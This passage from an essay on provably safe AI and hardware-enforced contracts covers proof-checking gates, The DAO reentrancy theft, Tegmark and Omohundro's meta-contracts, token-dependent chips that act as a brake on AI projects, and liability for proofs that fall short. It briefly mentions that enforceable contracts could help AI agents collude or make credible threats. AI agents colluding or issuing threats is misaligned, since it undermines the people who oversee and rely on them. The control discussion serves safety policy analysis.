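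A gate that searched for a new proof with the latest prover before every release would have blocked Ochem's code. A gate that only checks a complete stored proof, as in proof-carrying code, avoids this problem because the old proof remains valid. But engineers sometimes have to replace the checker, as they did after the bug in Lean's kernel, and the new checker might reject a proof format that the old one accepted.

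A strict gate would also delay urgent repairs. Suppose programmers can fix a fault in an hour but need three days to prove the new version correct. In the meantime, the company could switch off the affected feature, or two authorised people could sign a release allowing the new version to run for up to a week.

When an assumption changes, engineers may be able to repair only the parts of a proof that depend on it. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording which assumptions support each part of a contract's safety argument. If a payment company changes its access rules, for example, engineers can find the contracts that relied on the old ones and leave the rest alone.

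### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in agreement, and Ethereum's computers also run programs that hold and transfer money. No manager can stop a payment that the code allows. In the spring of 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into the fund. The fund's terms gave its code priority over any description in ordinary language.

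The code contained a mistake in the order of its steps. In simplified form, a withdrawal worked like this:

1. An investor with a balance of 100 ether asks to withdraw it.
2. The fund checks the balance and sends 100 ether.
3. The fund sets the balance to zero.

The investor could be another program, which would start running as soon as the money arrived. On 17 June 2016, an attacker's program requested another withdrawal before the fund reached the third step. The balance was still 100, so the fund paid again. By repeating this, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

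Nobody had formally proved The DAO's code correct. Trying to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their balance would probably have exposed the mistake. The fund is still relevant to binding proofs because the network enforced the code exactly as written, even though almost none of the investors wanted it to.

The code also required the attacker to wait several weeks before spending the money. Ethereum's developers used this time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the money to an account from which investors could recover it. Most of the network adopted the new version on 20 July. A minority objected that the code had been the agreement and continued the old record, in which the attacker kept the money. That record still exists as Ethereum Classic.

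Without the waiting period, the attacker could have sold the ether before anyone agreed on a remedy. A delay before large or irreversible transfers is therefore a sensible part of any automatic contract. The rescue also showed that the code was binding only while most of the network chose to run it. The majority's power to override the code helped the investors, but it could also be used to take money from its rightful owner, and nobody had agreed beforehand when its use would be legitimate.

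### Rules about changing rules

Tegmark and Omohundro would set in advance how rules can be changed. Their "provable meta-contracts" are rules about how people may create or change other rules, and secure hardware would enforce them. A meta-contract could define a voting procedure or require every rule to comply with local law. At the highest level, it might contain basic human values that all other rules must respect.

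For the pain pump, a meta-contract could allow a new permanent hourly limit only if:

- two of three parties sign it, namely the maker, the regulator and a panel of pain specialists;
- the new limit is no higher than 15 units;
- the updated software comes with a proof that it keeps to the new limit;
- seven days have passed since the signatures, so that others can object.

Hardware could check all four conditions, but it couldn't determine whether 12 units is a better limit than 10. Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion about local law is much harder to carry out. Laws use words such as "reasonable", and courts disagree about what those words mean, so the hardware would enforce one programmer's interpretation.

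Somebody must also decide who can change the meta-contract. If nobody can, any mistake in it is permanent, but if a group can, that group has the final authority. National constitutions have the same problem, although judges can reinterpret an old text without amending it, which isn't possible with rules built into hardware.

The number of keyholders who must approve a rule change also matters. If any one of five can change a rule, a thief needs only one key, but if all five must agree, one lost key prevents every future change. Requiring three of the five protects against the loss or theft of two keys.

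Tegmark and Omohundro also describe chips that work only while they receive a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to approved AI projects and shut a project down by withholding them. This would be an effective emergency brake, but a government could also use it against a news organisation or a political opponent. A fault in the supply could also stop every system that depended on it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that enormous work remains on the social design of such contracts. They add that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

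### Preventing a breach instead of punishing it

Legal scholars studied rules of this kind long before anyone proposed them for advanced AI. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does, and can take away freedoms that the law leaves them. Copyright law, for example, lets readers copy short passages for some purposes. If a publisher's software blocks all copying, readers lose this freedom in practice, although no legislature voted to remove it.

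In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Roger Brownsword imagines a golf club whose members at first keep their carts off the greens out of consideration for others. As membership changes, the club introduces a fine, which some members treat as a price. Finally, the club buys carts that stop automatically before they reach a green. The grass is safe, but staying off it no longer shows respect for other members. Brownsword worries that if technology removes too many such choices, people will lose the chance to do the right thing for the right reason.

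Preventing a breach also removes enforcers' discretion. A police officer can excuse a driver for speeding to a hospital. Because nobody can write a complete contract or law, such discretion often corrects mistakes in the wording. It can also be unfair, since officers may excuse some people more readily than others, while a gate gives the same response to everyone who makes the same request.

Appeals become less useful as well. People can often challenge a fine before paying it, but someone whose rent payment is blocked may lose their home while they appeal. A gate therefore needs a quick way to reach a person who can correct it. That person should know which condition failed, even if the gate hides the details from the AI agent.

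The most serious loss is the ability to break laws that people ought to break. In 1851 a crowd in Boston freed Shadrach Minkins, who had escaped slavery, from a courthouse where officials were holding him under the Fugitive Slave Act. Prosecutors charged several people over the rescue but won no convictions. If every carriage and ship had been unable to move without proof that its passengers were legally free, Minkins could not have reached Canada by either, and no jury would have had a say in the matter.

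These objections apply mainly to rules that constrain people. If a gate keeps a company's AI agent from spending more than 2,000 euros, an employee can still make a larger payment herself. Russell's chips would prevent people from running unproved software even on their own computers, so the objections to them are much stronger. But a penalty can't undo a catastrophe, and few people would defend the freedom to release a virus. The case for prevention is strongest where the harm is irreversible and nobody could have a good reason to cause it.

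### Who writes the specification

Russell was partly right that programs with their own safety proofs would make licensing authorities unnecessary. If a chip accepts any program with a valid proof, no official has to decide whether the programmer is trustworthy. An unknown student could qualify as easily as a large company, and an official couldn't favour a friend.

But some body has to specify what the proof must establish, revise that specification, approve proof checkers and respond when someone finds a gap. A licensing authority's mistake about one applicant mainly affects that applicant and the people who use its product, while a mistake in the specification affects every computer that enforces it. Proofs can therefore reduce the number of decisions officials make, but they make each remaining decision more important.

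The rest of Russell's testimony supports this conclusion. He called licensing AI providers a prerequisite for effective regulation, and noted that some 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits. He wanted the new federal agency to write rules itself, because AI changes too fast for Congress. The European Union, for example, had to add a section on large language models to its AI Act while still negotiating it. A specification built into hardware would go out of date just as quickly. His remark about licensing authorities is best understood as a claim about approving individual programs, a step that a proof can replace once an accountable body has written the rule.

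### Who is liable when an accepted proof proves inadequate

When a pump with a valid proof harms a patient, the proof helps narrow down the cause, because either something outside the theorem must have gone wrong or the theorem covered too little. Legal responsibility varies between countries, but it would usually fall roughly as follows.

| What went wrong | Who would probably have to answer for it |
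|---|---|
| The clock ran fast, although the proof assumed that it was accurate | The maker, which might recover money from the clock's supplier |
| The checker accepted an invalid proof | The maker, since free software usually comes without a warranty |
| The maker set a limit that was too high for ordinary patients | The maker |
| The law required a limit that was too high | Possibly nobody |
| A nurse loaded the wrong concentration | The hospital |
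| A doctor signed an unreasonable emergency release | The doctor or the hospital |

American courts usually treat compliance with a government safety standard as evidence in the maker's favour, but not as a complete defence. Medical devices are a partial exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval under the FDA's strictest procedure blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Infusion pumps generally reach the market by a less demanding route, so their makers remain open to such claims. If Congress gave an accepted proof the same effect as the strictest approval, patients could lose their right to compensation even for injuries the proof didn't cover.

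The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a proof of something narrower wouldn't show that the product is free of defects. But a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A legislature that imposes a specification could therefore leave victims with nobody they can successfully sue, since claims against governments over policy decisions rarely succeed. The legislature could set up a compensation fund instead, as the United States did for vaccine injuries in 1986.

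The law generally doesn't recognise AI agents as persons who can answer for a breach, though the people and companies behind them may be liable. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that, before signing, the parties to a contract list every assumption behind its guarantee and record who accepts responsibility for each one, what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails. Deposits or insurance could cover some losses. An automatic refund could also be used, but it would need its own safety argument, since a mistake in it could drain the account, as happened with The DAO.

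Such an agreement can't settle the claims of people who never signed it. Ciliberto and colleagues note that enforceable promises can also help agents collude or make more credible threats. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure before an Airlock enforces them. Somebody would need the authority to decide which contracts those are.

Liability should also depend on who controls the update keys. Under the European directive, manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by missing safety updates if they control the updates. A pump maker that holds the only key can't easily blame anyone else when it leaves a known fault unrepaired. If two of three parties have to approve each update, the maker can't act alone, and an injured patient may have to find out who refused approval.
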